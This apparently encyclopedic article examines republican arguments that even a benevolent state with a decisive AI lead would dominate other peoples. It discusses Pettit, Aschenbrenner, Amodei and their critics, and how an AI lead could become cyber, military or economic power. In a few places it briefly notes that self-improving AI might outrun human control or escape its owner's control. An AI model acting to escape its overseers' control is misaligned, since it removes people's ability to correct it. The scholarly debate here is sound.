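# Non-domination and self-determination objections to benevolent AI hegemony

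## The objection and the idea of domination behind it

The non-domination and self-determination objections to benevolent AI hegemony are two arguments in political philosophy about how one country's large lead in artificial intelligence would affect other countries. AI hegemony is a position in which AI gives one state so much power over others that they cannot check it. A hegemon is benevolent if it aims at the good of other peoples and does not in fact abuse its power. Both arguments assume that the abuses people usually fear from such a lead, such as conquest or extortion, will not happen. Proponents say that other peoples would still have a complaint, because they would live at another state's discretion and would no longer govern themselves.

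The complaint about discretion comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that defines freedom as non-domination, or being securely independent of another's will. The tradition runs from ancient Rome through the Italian city republics to the English, American and French revolutions. The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to turn it into a modern theory. Its standard example of domination is a slave with a kind master.

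### The slave of a kind master

Pettit retells the Roman version in Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. The master is gentle, lets the slave do nearly anything, and is so gullible that the slave can always outwit him. The Romans still called this slave unfree, because he had a master (*dominus*) and could do only what that master allowed.

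On the view that Isaiah Berlin made standard in the twentieth century, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, so a slave whose master leaves him alone is to that extent free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes some odd results of this view. A kind master's slave is freer than a cruel master's slave, and a slave who learns to please his master becomes freer as the interference gets rarer. Both men are better off than they might be, but republicans deny that they are any freer, because their masters may still do the same things to them. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

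Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, builds the case from Berlin's own argument. Berlin had attacked the idea, which Pettit finds in Thomas Hobbes, that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they happen to want. On that view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin concluded that a choice is free only if every door is open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit then adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at his own discretion. Even if all the doors are open, getting through one now depends on the doorkeeper's will, so he is ultimately in charge. A slave who charms his master is like the contented prisoner, except that he changes his master's wishes instead of his own, and both remain under someone else's control.

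Pettit's modern parallels are a husband in a society that gives husbands powers over their wives, and an employer who can fire staff at will. Either may be kind, and may even wish he did not have the power, but his wife or employee still depends on his continued goodwill.

### Interference, unchecked power and domination

Pettit's most recent definitions are in *Domination and Subordination* (September 2026), a paper for a colloquium at New York University. In the paper, another agent interferes with a person's choice between available options by knowingly removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent can remove an option by force or just by controlling the agenda. Replacement usually means attaching a penalty, so that the option of speaking out becomes the option of speaking out and losing one's job.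 Misrepresentation includes both lying and manipulating how someone sees the options. Some philosophers count only removal as interference, and others drop the requirement that the interfering party act knowingly.

A benevolent hegemon will presumably give many gifts, and whether a gift is interference depends on whether the recipient can refuse it. Offering a reward that someone can turn down adds an option and takes none away, so it is not interference. Pettit notes that a benefit one cannot refuse reduces freedom just as a penalty would, however welcome it is. A hegemon that puts a vaccine in its neighbours' drinking water, instead of offering it to them, interferes with them even if every one of them would have accepted it.

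Power to interfere is unchecked when its holder can use it at will, without control by those subject to it. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, uses a similar definition from Pettit's work of the 1990s, in which the stronger party can interfere in some of the weaker party's choices whenever it likes and without having to answer for it. The older word for such power is "arbitrary", which has caused confusion because it can be taken to mean "unjust". Pettit therefore distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which is an unchecked power, from a power of arbitrary interference, which suggests a power to interfere wrongfully.

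Unchecked power is different from the power to interfere wrongfully. If an employer can fire anyone for any reason but has so far fired only thieves, we can find out whether his power is unchecked by reading the contracts and the labour law, without deciding whether the dismissals were fair. Similarly, suppose a hegemon's machinery somehow let it overrule foreign governments only where this would be good for their citizens. People who think such benefit is enough to justify interference would say the hegemon had no power to interfere wrongfully, but its power would still be unchecked if those citizens had no say over when and how it stepped in. The distinction also matters for theory because, if domination meant exposure to injustice, nobody could tell who was free without first working out what justice requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the idea of freedom would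 then become a general account of the human good.

The classic example of checked interference comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes. They interfere with him forcibly, but on his instructions. In Pettit's everyday version, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob must answer to Andrea for what he does with the key, so he has no unchecked power over her. If the crew had tied Ulysses up on their own initiative, even for the same good reason, they would have had unchecked power over him.

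Republicans disagree about how power must be checked. Pettit and many others require control by the people affected. Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, requires that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain the power. A hegemon that bound itself with published rules might satisfy Lovett if the rules were hard to undo. It would satisfy Pettit only if other peoples had some control over it, so the objection to benevolent hegemony applies most widely under his version.

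Domination is subjection to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses it. It comes in degrees. The power may be a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, or rest on a lasting inequality, like that of a husband backed by law. It may allow only light penalties or very heavy ones, and using it may have no drawbacks for its holder or considerable ones. The victim need not know about the power at the time, and may learn of it later and realise they had been less free than they thought. Pettit argues that the dominating party does have to know, because an agent unaware of its own resources is not really able to use them. On this account, a state that had acquired an overwhelming capability without recognising it would not yet dominate anyone.

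### Control without interference

Suppose a small country is debating a tax on foreign software, and a far stronger state doesn't want it to pass. The stronger state can interfere, for instance by imposing sanctions so that the small country can't tax the software without losing an export market.

The stronger state can also let the debate run, watch, and be ready to step in if the vote goes against its wishes. Pettit called this "invigilation" in earlier work, after the British word for supervising an exam, and calls it "standby control" in his 2024 chapter. If the stronger state accepts the tax, the tax passes without interference, but only by that state's permission, just as the slave has a day off only by the master's permission.

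Or the ministers may guess that the stronger state would dislike the tax and never draft it. This is control by intimidation, which doesn't require an open threat. Such a threat would count as interference, but fear can control people without one, and Pettit quotes Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power". A benevolent hegemon could easily control other governments in this way without meaning to, if they changed their plans to suit what they imagined it wanted. Its good intentions would not help much, since it would never see the plans they had dropped.

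### The eyeball test

No law protects anyone completely, so republicans need a way to judge how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear those others' power to interfere with them, or to defer because of it. The protection has to cover what he calls the basic liberties, which are choices, such as speech, association and movement, that matter for living well in a given society and that everyone there can exercise at the same time.

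The test is whether people have "good reason" for fear or deference, whatever they actually feel. A timid person who dreads everybody may therefore pass, while a defiant slave who stares his master down still fails. Flattering a rich acquaintance in the hope of affection is deference, but it doesn't count because it does not come from the acquaintance's power to interfere. People with unequal wealth can pass the test. One citizen may travel by private plane and another by bus, so long as neither is in the other's power. The law need not provide all the protection, since Pettit allows that social norms and the prospect of ostracism may be enough to restrain the rich. The kind master's slave fails because, although he may be fond of his master, he has every reason to keep him happy.

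What people need to pass the eyeball test changes over time. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) cites Adam Smith's point that people in eighteenth-century Britain needed linen shirts and leather shoes to meet one another as equals, and suggests that access to technology plausibly plays a similar role now. Pettit proposes a counterpart to the test for relations between peoples, which is whether their representatives can talk straight to one another.

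### From the master to the hegemon

Republican thinkers applied the slave's case to whole peoples long before AI. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax on the American colonies, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Parliament was proving to be a kindly boss, as Pettit puts it in the Persuasion interview, but the colonists objected to having a boss at all. Joseph Priestley, the English chemist and political writer, argued in 1769 that a power that could make the Americans pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

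The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalises the point with an imaginary colony whose rulers mostly leave it alone. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom were the absence of interference, independence would have made them less free, a conclusion few people would accept. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) adds that a benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects very well against one another, but they would depend on its good will for that protection, and nothing would oblige the government to continue it.

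A modern hegemon need not govern other peoples to interfere in their decisions. Pettit counts it as interference when a state intervenes militarily, imposes a sanction that penalizes a policy, or threatens to keep a country out of important forums and agreements. By "a people" he means the persons over whom a state rules and in whose name it acts, whether or not they share a culture or ethnicity. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies the idea of domination directly to AI, making non-domination one of six dimensions on which to judge a superintelligent authority. The governing power there is itself an AI, whereas the objection to benevolent AI hegemony concerns a state that has AI at its disposal.

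1. A state with a large enough lead in AI could interfere at will in other peoples' central choices.
2. Subjection to such a power is domination, even if the state that holds it never uses it.
3. Dominating a people wrongs its members.
4. So AI hegemony wrongs other peoples, however benevolent it is.

Premise 1 is a claim about technology and politics, and it depends heavily on the words "large enough". A state with somewhat better models than its rivals has no such power. The lead must let the state coerce, penalise or deceive other governments while losing little itself, and they must be unable to prevent it. Premise 2 extends the case of the kind master, and philosophers who think that unused power is bad only because its holder might one day use it will reject it. Premise 3 has to show how a state's position gives persons a complaint. Pettit sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate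 body as such. He objects to it because citizens cannot fully control a state that outsiders dominate.

None of the premises mentions the hegemon's motives, so its good character does not answer them. A defender has to show that one of the premises is false, and a long record of decent behaviour is not relevant to any of them except perhaps the second, for those who think of unused power as a risk. Nor can the hegemon solve the problem just by disowning its power. In the Persuasion interview, Mounk brings up John Stuart Mill, who wanted to renounce the rights over his wife that English law gave him and found that he could not. A hegemon could do more than Mill, by sharing its technology or submitting to outside control, but if it did so effectively, other states could check it and it would no longer be a hegemon.

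The separate argument from self-determination is that a people has a claim to decide for itself how it is governed and what its institutions are for. A hegemon that decides these matters for a people violates that claim, even if it decides them better than the people would have.

In the argument, "wrongs" means only that the members of other peoples have a real moral complaint. The argument leaves open whether AI hegemony would be worse than every alternative, and whether a state could ever be justified in seeking it. Suppose a doctor breaks a promise to meet a friend because a stranger has collapsed in the street. The doctor did the right thing but still owes the friend an explanation and perhaps another evening. Philosophers call a consideration *pro tanto* if it counts but others may outweigh it. Pettit himself says that the domination of a choice may always be *pro tanto* bad, and his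 2024 chapter leaves room for values other than non-domination. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still prefer a benevolent hegemon to, say, a war between equals. Other peoples could then fairly ask the hegemon to give up its power, or let them control it, as soon as the danger of war had passed.

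## What benevolent AI hegemony would be, and how much power an AI lead could give

The argument's first premise is that a state with a large enough lead in AI could interfere at will in other peoples' central choices. Testing this premise requires a clearer idea of what AI hegemony is and an explanation of how better software could give one government power over another.

### Hegemony and its neighbours

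Under AI hegemony, no other state or likely alliance of states could stop the leading state from interfering or hold it accountable for what it does.

A commercial lead is far from hegemony. Suppose Brazil's banks all rent American models because they are the best. American firms earn a lot of money, but if the banks could switch within a week to a slightly worse model from elsewhere, a threat to cut them off would not frighten them. Military primacy can also fall short of hegemony, because the state with the strongest armed forces may still be unable to attack a nuclear-armed rival without risking its own cities. An AI hegemon would either have escaped that risk or be able to interfere without provoking nuclear retaliation.

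An empire in the formal sense claims legal authority over the places it rules, and usually sends officials to run them. An AI hegemon could leave every foreign parliament, flag and seat at the United Nations in place. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. A world government under the joint control of all peoples would be a singleton but not a hegemon, because the people subject to its power would control it. A hegemon need not be a singleton, because it may let other states decide most things for themselves.

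Bostrom also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to achieve "complete world domination". The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt this definition in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Hegemony requires less power than that. A state that could wreck any other country's economy, but could not take over and govern the world, would lack a decisive strategic advantage, yet every other government would have reason to fear it.

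### Two plans for a lead

Two arguments from 2024 come close to proposing benevolent AI hegemony. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one in *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the best human scientists, to give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't", and he feared that the Chinese Communist Party would get there first. He therefore argued that the United States had to win, and then "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". His model was nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses of the technology if they accepted limits on weapons, and backed the bargain with military power.

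Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clearly going to win. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept rules on safety and proliferation. He called this position "leadership" and "preeminence", but it fits the definition of benevolent hegemony well. If American power were as great as he expected, nobody could hold the United States to its guarantee. He acknowledged that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, but he hoped that the American tradition of letting very different values flourish would be enough restraint.

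Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. According to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026), he told his investors in a letter on 24 November 2026 that full superintelligence would arrive in 2028 and that most of today's companies would lose their value before then. In the same letter, he reported that the fund had lost 65% in the third quarter.

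Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the other argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted democracies to form an "entente", an alliance that would use AI to gain military superiority. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the outcome he imagined as perhaps the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argued that it would damage American security.

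Amodei later proposed terms for the alliance in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would use AI to defend each other and would have to renounce AI-powered repression, but each would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Other countries could join once they met the alliance's standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but he also wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear.

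*The Adolescence of Technology* ranks democracies with strong AI as the second most serious danger, after the Chinese Communist Party, because they too could turn it on their own people. A critic in Current Affairs is therefore a little unfair to call Amodei's picture of good democracies against bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". Although a coalition is not a single state, a country outside it would hardly notice the difference if the members acted together, and a country inside it might still be at the mercy of whichever member made the best models.

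In the autumn of 2026 Amodei began arguing for slower AI progress, but he still wanted the United States to lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and progress might outrun human control. He thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the labs, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. The United States would work with China on safety but keep its export controls. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is already running a 14-day version of the speed limit. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic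 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has delayed some training.

The research institute RAND, which had also used the word "entente", published a longer strategy in 2026. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go, so the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. One purpose of the strategy is still to secure American geopolitical advantage.

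### From better AI to power over governments

Cyber operations need the least new hardware. Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world. A state with such AI could freeze a neighbour's tax payments after its parliament passed an unwelcome law, or read its cabinet's messages before a negotiation. It could also use personalised propaganda to mislead the neighbour's voters about their choices.

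Good defences might stop all this, and Amodei has some hope that they can keep up with attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have seldom had very large effects, even in wars involving the states best at them. That record may be a poor guide to newer systems, since Amodei says that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled" the cybersecurity landscape in 2026. He also believes that only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI. A country without such AI would have to rely on someone else's for its defence, and it would be no safer if it relied on the state it was worried about.

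The case for a military route rests largely on an analogy in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but its weapons were twenty to thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted a hundred hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of one to three years in AI would become a lead of at least ten to thirty years in weapons. Amodei similarly suggests that a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

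How much military power an AI lead could give depends on how much AI shortens the time needed to design and build weapons. A new drone design gives no military advantage until factories have made the drones in large numbers, and AI speeds up design more easily than production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that AI would quickly bring military dominance. Robotics has also progressed comparatively slowly, which makes a sudden, large increase in new weapons less likely.

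Nuclear weapons are the other obstacle. Aschenbrenner thought better sensors could find the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Amodei lists similar possibilities but allows that they may not be feasible. Even if deterrence holds, it protects only the few countries that have nuclear weapons and the allies they would fight for. It also does little against interference short of an attack, such as freezing a country's payment system, because no government would start a nuclear war over that.

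Faster research could make a small lead grow, though it coerces nobody by itself. Amodei warns that if each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leader may gain a "runaway advantage". In *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, the Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner's letter cites some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI's help with research. Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring about three years' worth of progress at the pace of 2024.

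A company that improves 1.9 times as fast makes almost 23 months of progress in a year, measured at the old pace. A rival still moving at the old pace would fall about another 11 months behind every year. If the rival got the same boost from its own AI, it would fall no further behind in time, but a six-month gap would mean nearly twice as large a difference in ability. The process could halt if researchers ran out of easy improvements, if rivals copied the leader's, or if the leader held back, as Amodei's speed limits would require.

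Economic growth is a slower route to power. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible once robots can do physical work. If two economies start equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. It could make more of any weapon than the second, and it could punish the second by closing its markets to it, with little loss to itself. Being richer would not in itself be interference. Poorer countries could protect themselves by trading with one another and adopting the same machines. They would have some time to do this, because robots need mines, factories and power stations before they can multiply. Aschenbrenner expects AI to start speeding up this physical side of growth only from 2028.

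The leading state would not need superintelligence to control access to AI. It could order its companies to switch off their models abroad, or stop the sale of chips. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. If a foreign hospital already relies on such a model, switching it off counts as interference. The best protection is a model with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Once a country has a copy running on its own machines, no foreign government can switch it off, although the country will still need someone to supply new chips.

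### Why winning may not bring domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build human-level AI would get a decisive strategic advantage, because it might also need to be far ahead of its rivals. They imagine numbering the levels of AI capability. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but give only a modest edge over a rival at level 29. People who expect the winner to take everything seem to assume that at some level AI gives its owner complete power over anyone one level below, but there may be no such level.

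Getting far ahead is hard because following is easier than leading. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation), or steal the leader's model outright. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a common security scale, where level 5 means that a company can hold off the best-resourced states. A state that expects to lose may also sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. Very fast self-improvement might not help the leader, since it would raise the chance that the leader lost control of its own AI, in which case no state would dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, since companies could, for instance, tighten their security, perhaps with AI's help. They conclude only that people should modestly lower their estimate of what a state would gain by racing.

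Aschenbrenner agreed with much of this in 2024. He thought China could match the United States by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms, unless the labs secured those algorithms very soon. He differs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly on whether security can improve quickly enough and whether a lead of a year or two would be decisive.

In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

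A lead in chips is probably a more durable source of power than a lead in models, and this is the best answer available to Amodei. He ranks China second only to the United States in AI, but says that it is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. A chip factory is much harder to copy than a model, which a spy can copy in an afternoon. A state that can run a hundred copies of a system for every copy its rival can run may stay well ahead in research and cyber operations even after the rival has stolen the system. The lead in chips would shrink, though, as China learned to make better chips or as AI came to need fewer of them.

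All these doubts concern close competitors. China has spies, missiles and AI of its own, but most countries have nothing comparable. A lead far too small to give the United States power over China might be more than enough to give it power over Uruguay.

### Degrees of dependence and domination

| Position | What the leading state can do | What other states can do about it | Does the objection apply? |
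|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Cut off AI services that another country uses, and so cause it real trouble | Change supplier, run their own models or retaliate | Not yet |
| Lopsided power | Force or penalise weaker states on central matters at little cost | Major rivals can protect themselves, but weaker states cannot | Yes, for the weaker peoples |
| AI hegemony | Do the same to any state | Nothing that would stop it or make it answer, even together | Yes, for every other people |
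| Complete domination | Replace any government and rule in its place | Nothing | Yes, in its severest form |

The objection begins to apply when dependence gives one country lopsided power over another. Suppose a country runs its tax office, hospitals and air defences on foreign models. If it can move them to another supplier in a few weeks, the first supplier's government has some influence but can't threaten it with much. If moving would take five years, or if the only other supplier always follows the first one's lead, that government can demand concessions on almost any matter it cares about. A rival great power might step in to protect the weaker country, but the weaker country would then depend on its protector. Some people would say great powers already have this much power over their small neighbours.

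Premise 1 therefore does not depend on a decisive strategic advantage. It is most plausible when applied to weak states, because any one of several routes might suffice against them, and controlling access requires little beyond what the leading state already has. For a nuclear power with its own chips and nearly equal AI, the premise is still a forecast. It would come true only if self-improving AI turned a short lead into a very long one, the leader kept control of that AI, and its rivals failed to steal it or bomb the data centres first.

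## Whether power that is never used can dominate

In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit rejected the idea of a single benevolent state acting as the world's police officer. Such a state would rarely need to interfere with other states, because they would adjust to its wishes. We could therefore learn little about how free they were from how rarely it interfered.

Premise 2 applies the same thought to AI, holding that subjection to a hegemon's power is domination even if the hegemon never uses that power. This is true by definition if "domination" means what Pettit means by it, so critics dispute the definition's usefulness. Some deny that unused power reduces freedom except through the risk that its holder will use it. Others think the definition covers so much that nobody could ever escape domination, or that republicans misdescribe what is bad about having a master.

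### The chance of interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, both critics of Pettit, define freedom as not being prevented by other people from acting. In the simplest form of this view, which Moen sets out, nobody makes you unfree just by having power over you.

Carter and Shnayderman (2018) argue in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that, when measuring freedom, we should count combinations of actions as well as single ones. Suppose a small state will lose its export market if it votes against the hegemon at the United Nations. It can cast that vote or keep its market, but it is less free than a state that can do both. Similarly, a slave who has to flatter his master loses many combinations of actions.

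For each action, they also ask how likely someone else would be to stop a person who tried it. The more likely the interference, the less free the person is. Unused power therefore reduces freedom, but only in proportion to the chance that its holder will use it.

Suppose a government never drafts a tax because it knows Pettit's police officer would stop it. Carter counts the tax as lost even though no one has interfered, because interference would be nearly certain if the government tried. The fact that other states adjust to a powerful one therefore cannot decide between the two views. Pettit and Carter disagree about a powerful state that would let the tax through even though it disliked it.

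According to Carter and Shnayderman, the usual reply to that case is that it is highly unrealistic. If it did occur, the weaker party would not suffer precariousness or constant fear, and so would have no reason to call itself unfree. They also quote Kramer's advice that anyone who wants to make oppression unlikely should normally stop people from accumulating so much power in the first place. In practice, the two sides may therefore want much the same institutions. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) suggests two reasons why they might also agree about who is free. Domination may just be a certain pattern of prevention, or it may be something separate that usually accompanies that pattern. Which of these is right hardly matters for ordinary tyrants, but it matters for a benevolent hegemon because we are assuming the kindness that tyrants normally lack.

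Goldwater, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, notes that Carter and Kramer concede that a slave's exposure to interference is contingent and does not follow from slavery itself. A slave could in principle run a smaller risk of interference than a free man with violent neighbours, and on the probability view the slave would to that extent be the freer of the two. Republicans take this as a refutation of the view. Carter can answer that such slaves have never been common enough to shape our idea of slavery, and that we should expect our intuitions about them to be mistaken.

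### Ten policies and a one per cent chance

Suppose a small country's government has ten policies to choose from, and a well-meaning hegemon has a 1% chance of blocking each one. On the probability view, the government has lost very little. The expected number of open policies falls from 10 to 9.9. If the government tries only one policy, it has a 99% chance of succeeding. If it tries all ten, and the chances are independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting through the whole list (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904).

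On the republican view, all ten options have changed, because each now depends on the hegemon's permission. "Tax foreign software", for example, has become "tax foreign software, if the hegemon allows it". That condition would remain even if the chance of a veto were cut to one in a million.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that this means neglecting probability. They want a person to have the best possible chance of escaping interference if a powerful party turned hostile, however likely or unlikely that is. A 1% chance that a policy is blocked can arise in different ways. A bad-tempered neighbour might want to block half of the country's policies but succeed only one time in fifty, while the hegemon wants to block only one policy in a hundred but always succeeds. On Carter's way of counting, the two threats are equal because each gives a 1% chance of interference.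 Lovett and Pettit would look only at what happens once the stronger party has turned against the policy. The country then has a 98% chance of getting past the neighbour and no chance of getting past the hegemon.

One can still ask why the extra clause matters when the hegemon is almost sure to say yes. Many options come with conditions that nobody minds. A government may plan to hold a ceremony outdoors if it doesn't rain, for example, and the chance of rain is usually well above 1%. Republicans have to say that depending on another's will is different from depending on the weather. Pettit's September 2026 paper, *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes two grounds for concern about a power of interference. The first is that its holder might use it, and this concern grows with the probability of use. The second is being under someone's power at all, which remains a concern however low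 that probability falls. The distinction makes the disagreement clear, but it will not persuade someone who feels only the first concern.

More persuasive evidence comes from how third parties behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026) mentions that a wife's subjection to her husband can affect how other people treat her, for instance whether they offer her work. Peoples under a hegemon could suffer in the same way. A foreign bank asked to finance a pipeline might call the hegemon's embassy before the country's own energy ministry. The hegemon would have said and done nothing, and might not want this deference, yet the ministry would already have less influence. Carter would probably have to call this a loss of something other than freedom, since declining to lend doesn't prevent anyone from building, but it would still be a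 present loss.

The 1% figure may also be too low. A hegemon's record of not abusing its power doesn't show that abuse was unlikely, since a man may text at the wheel for years and never hit anyone. Governments also change, and a hegemon's power would pass to people nobody can now name. If every election carried a 5% chance of bringing in a government that would abuse the power, there would be about a 40% chance of getting at least one such government in ten elections. Those numbers are invented, but they show how someone can reject the republican idea of freedom and still think that a hegemon with a spotless record makes other peoples considerably less free.

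### Could everyone be dominated already?

Republicans care about interference even when it is improbable, which creates a difficulty because the possibility of interference is everywhere. Carter and Shnayderman describe a man called Mark whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife whenever he took a nap. They use the example against a neighbouring theory, because republicans can reply that his wife could not stab him with impunity, so her power over him is not unchecked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how good the police must be for this reply to work, and whether it is enough if 70% of stabbings lead to prosecution. Even if all of them do, some people will still get stabbed. A hegemon does not raise this difficulty, since nobody would be able to punish it.

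Power held by a group is a harder case. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. One master wants to interfere and the other two refuse. The slave is clearly at the mercy of those two, because he could be overpowered if either changed his mind. If the third master becomes kind as well, two masters would have to change their minds, but the slave still does what he likes only because his masters let him, and it still makes sense for him to try to please them.

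Simpson's more realistic case is a young Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that custom reserves for higher castes. He is strong and carries a knife, so one attacker could not hurt him, but several could. Suppose every villager has come to despise the caste system, and he fills his bucket without worrying about them. Only their consciences hold them back. Simpson argues that the villagers still dominate him by Pettit's standard, which counts only checks that come from outside a powerful person's own will. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible, even for kings and generals, because a large enough group could overpower anyone.

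He has a more specific argument about the state. Republicans rely on citizens to stop the state from dominating them, so the citizens together must be strong enough to defeat it. But a body of people that can defeat the state can surely overpower any one of its members, so either the state dominates each citizen or the people do.

If Simpson is right, premise 2 is true but useless. Some combination of other countries could overwhelm almost any country, so nearly every people would already live under domination, and a hegemon would merely replace many potential masters with an actual one. Other peoples might still dislike the change, but they couldn't object that it had taken away their independence.

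Lovett and Pettit reply by examining how groups gain the ability to act. Shoppers together push up the price of eggs without any common purpose. A corporation has a structure for forming judgements and pursuing goals, so it can act on its own plans. People in a boycott fall in between, as a team with a shared but limited purpose. Lovett and Pettit accept that actual groups can dominate people, but they object to crediting people who merely might form a team with the abilities the team would have.

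Pettit distinguishes two kinds of possibility in his 2026 paper. If it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, that agent has power over you now. If it is only possible *that* an agent with such power will one day exist, you have a reason to take precautions but are not yet dominated. His example of a dominating group is a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the rest would back him up if he told you to get out. If they all hated you but didn't know that the others did, they would not yet have that power. Pettit answers Simpson's argument about the state similarly. The citizens of a democracy have plans for voting and protesting but no shared plan for persecuting their neighbour, just as motorists can all keep to the rules of the road without thereby being able to organise an attack on cyclists.

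Switzerland shows how the distinction would work between countries. Germany, France, Italy and Austria could severely damage its economy by closing their borders to its trade. If the four were unconnected and had never discussed doing this, Lovett and Pettit would say that they did not dominate the Swiss. But all four belong to the European Union, which sets a common trade policy for its members, so the Swiss have better grounds for complaint than they would if the four were unconnected.

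The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as having an ad hoc feel, and reports Simpson's 2019 rejoinder that many large or well-placed groups would still be capable of acting as a team. But premise 2 doesn't depend on settling where coalitions begin to dominate. A state already has a government that makes plans and forces that carry them out, and an AI hegemon also has a fair idea of its own strength, so it will count as dominating others even if few other groups do.

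Simpson's own remedy threatens the premise more. He thinks people cannot be free unless their fellow citizens are virtuous, so he gives up the rule that only outside checks count. If the villagers' decency can make the Dalit free, a defender of hegemony may ask why the hegemon's decency can't do the same for Portugal. Part of the answer is that many villagers would have to turn against the Dalit together, and those who didn't could defend him. The hegemon is a single government, and nobody could defend Portugal if it changed its mind. Relying on the hegemon's virtue is therefore far more dangerous, but it isn't clear that it differs in kind from relying on the villagers' virtue unless one already accepts Pettit's view.

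Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have tried another way to exclude remote threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think we can ignore the possibility that someone is hostile if nothing important would change if everyone learned that he isn't. In a traditional patriarchal society, news that a particular husband is kind might lead employers to offer his wife a job, so we can't ignore the possibility that he is unkind, and he dominates her. In San Francisco, where people expect husbands not to interfere, the same news would change nothing.

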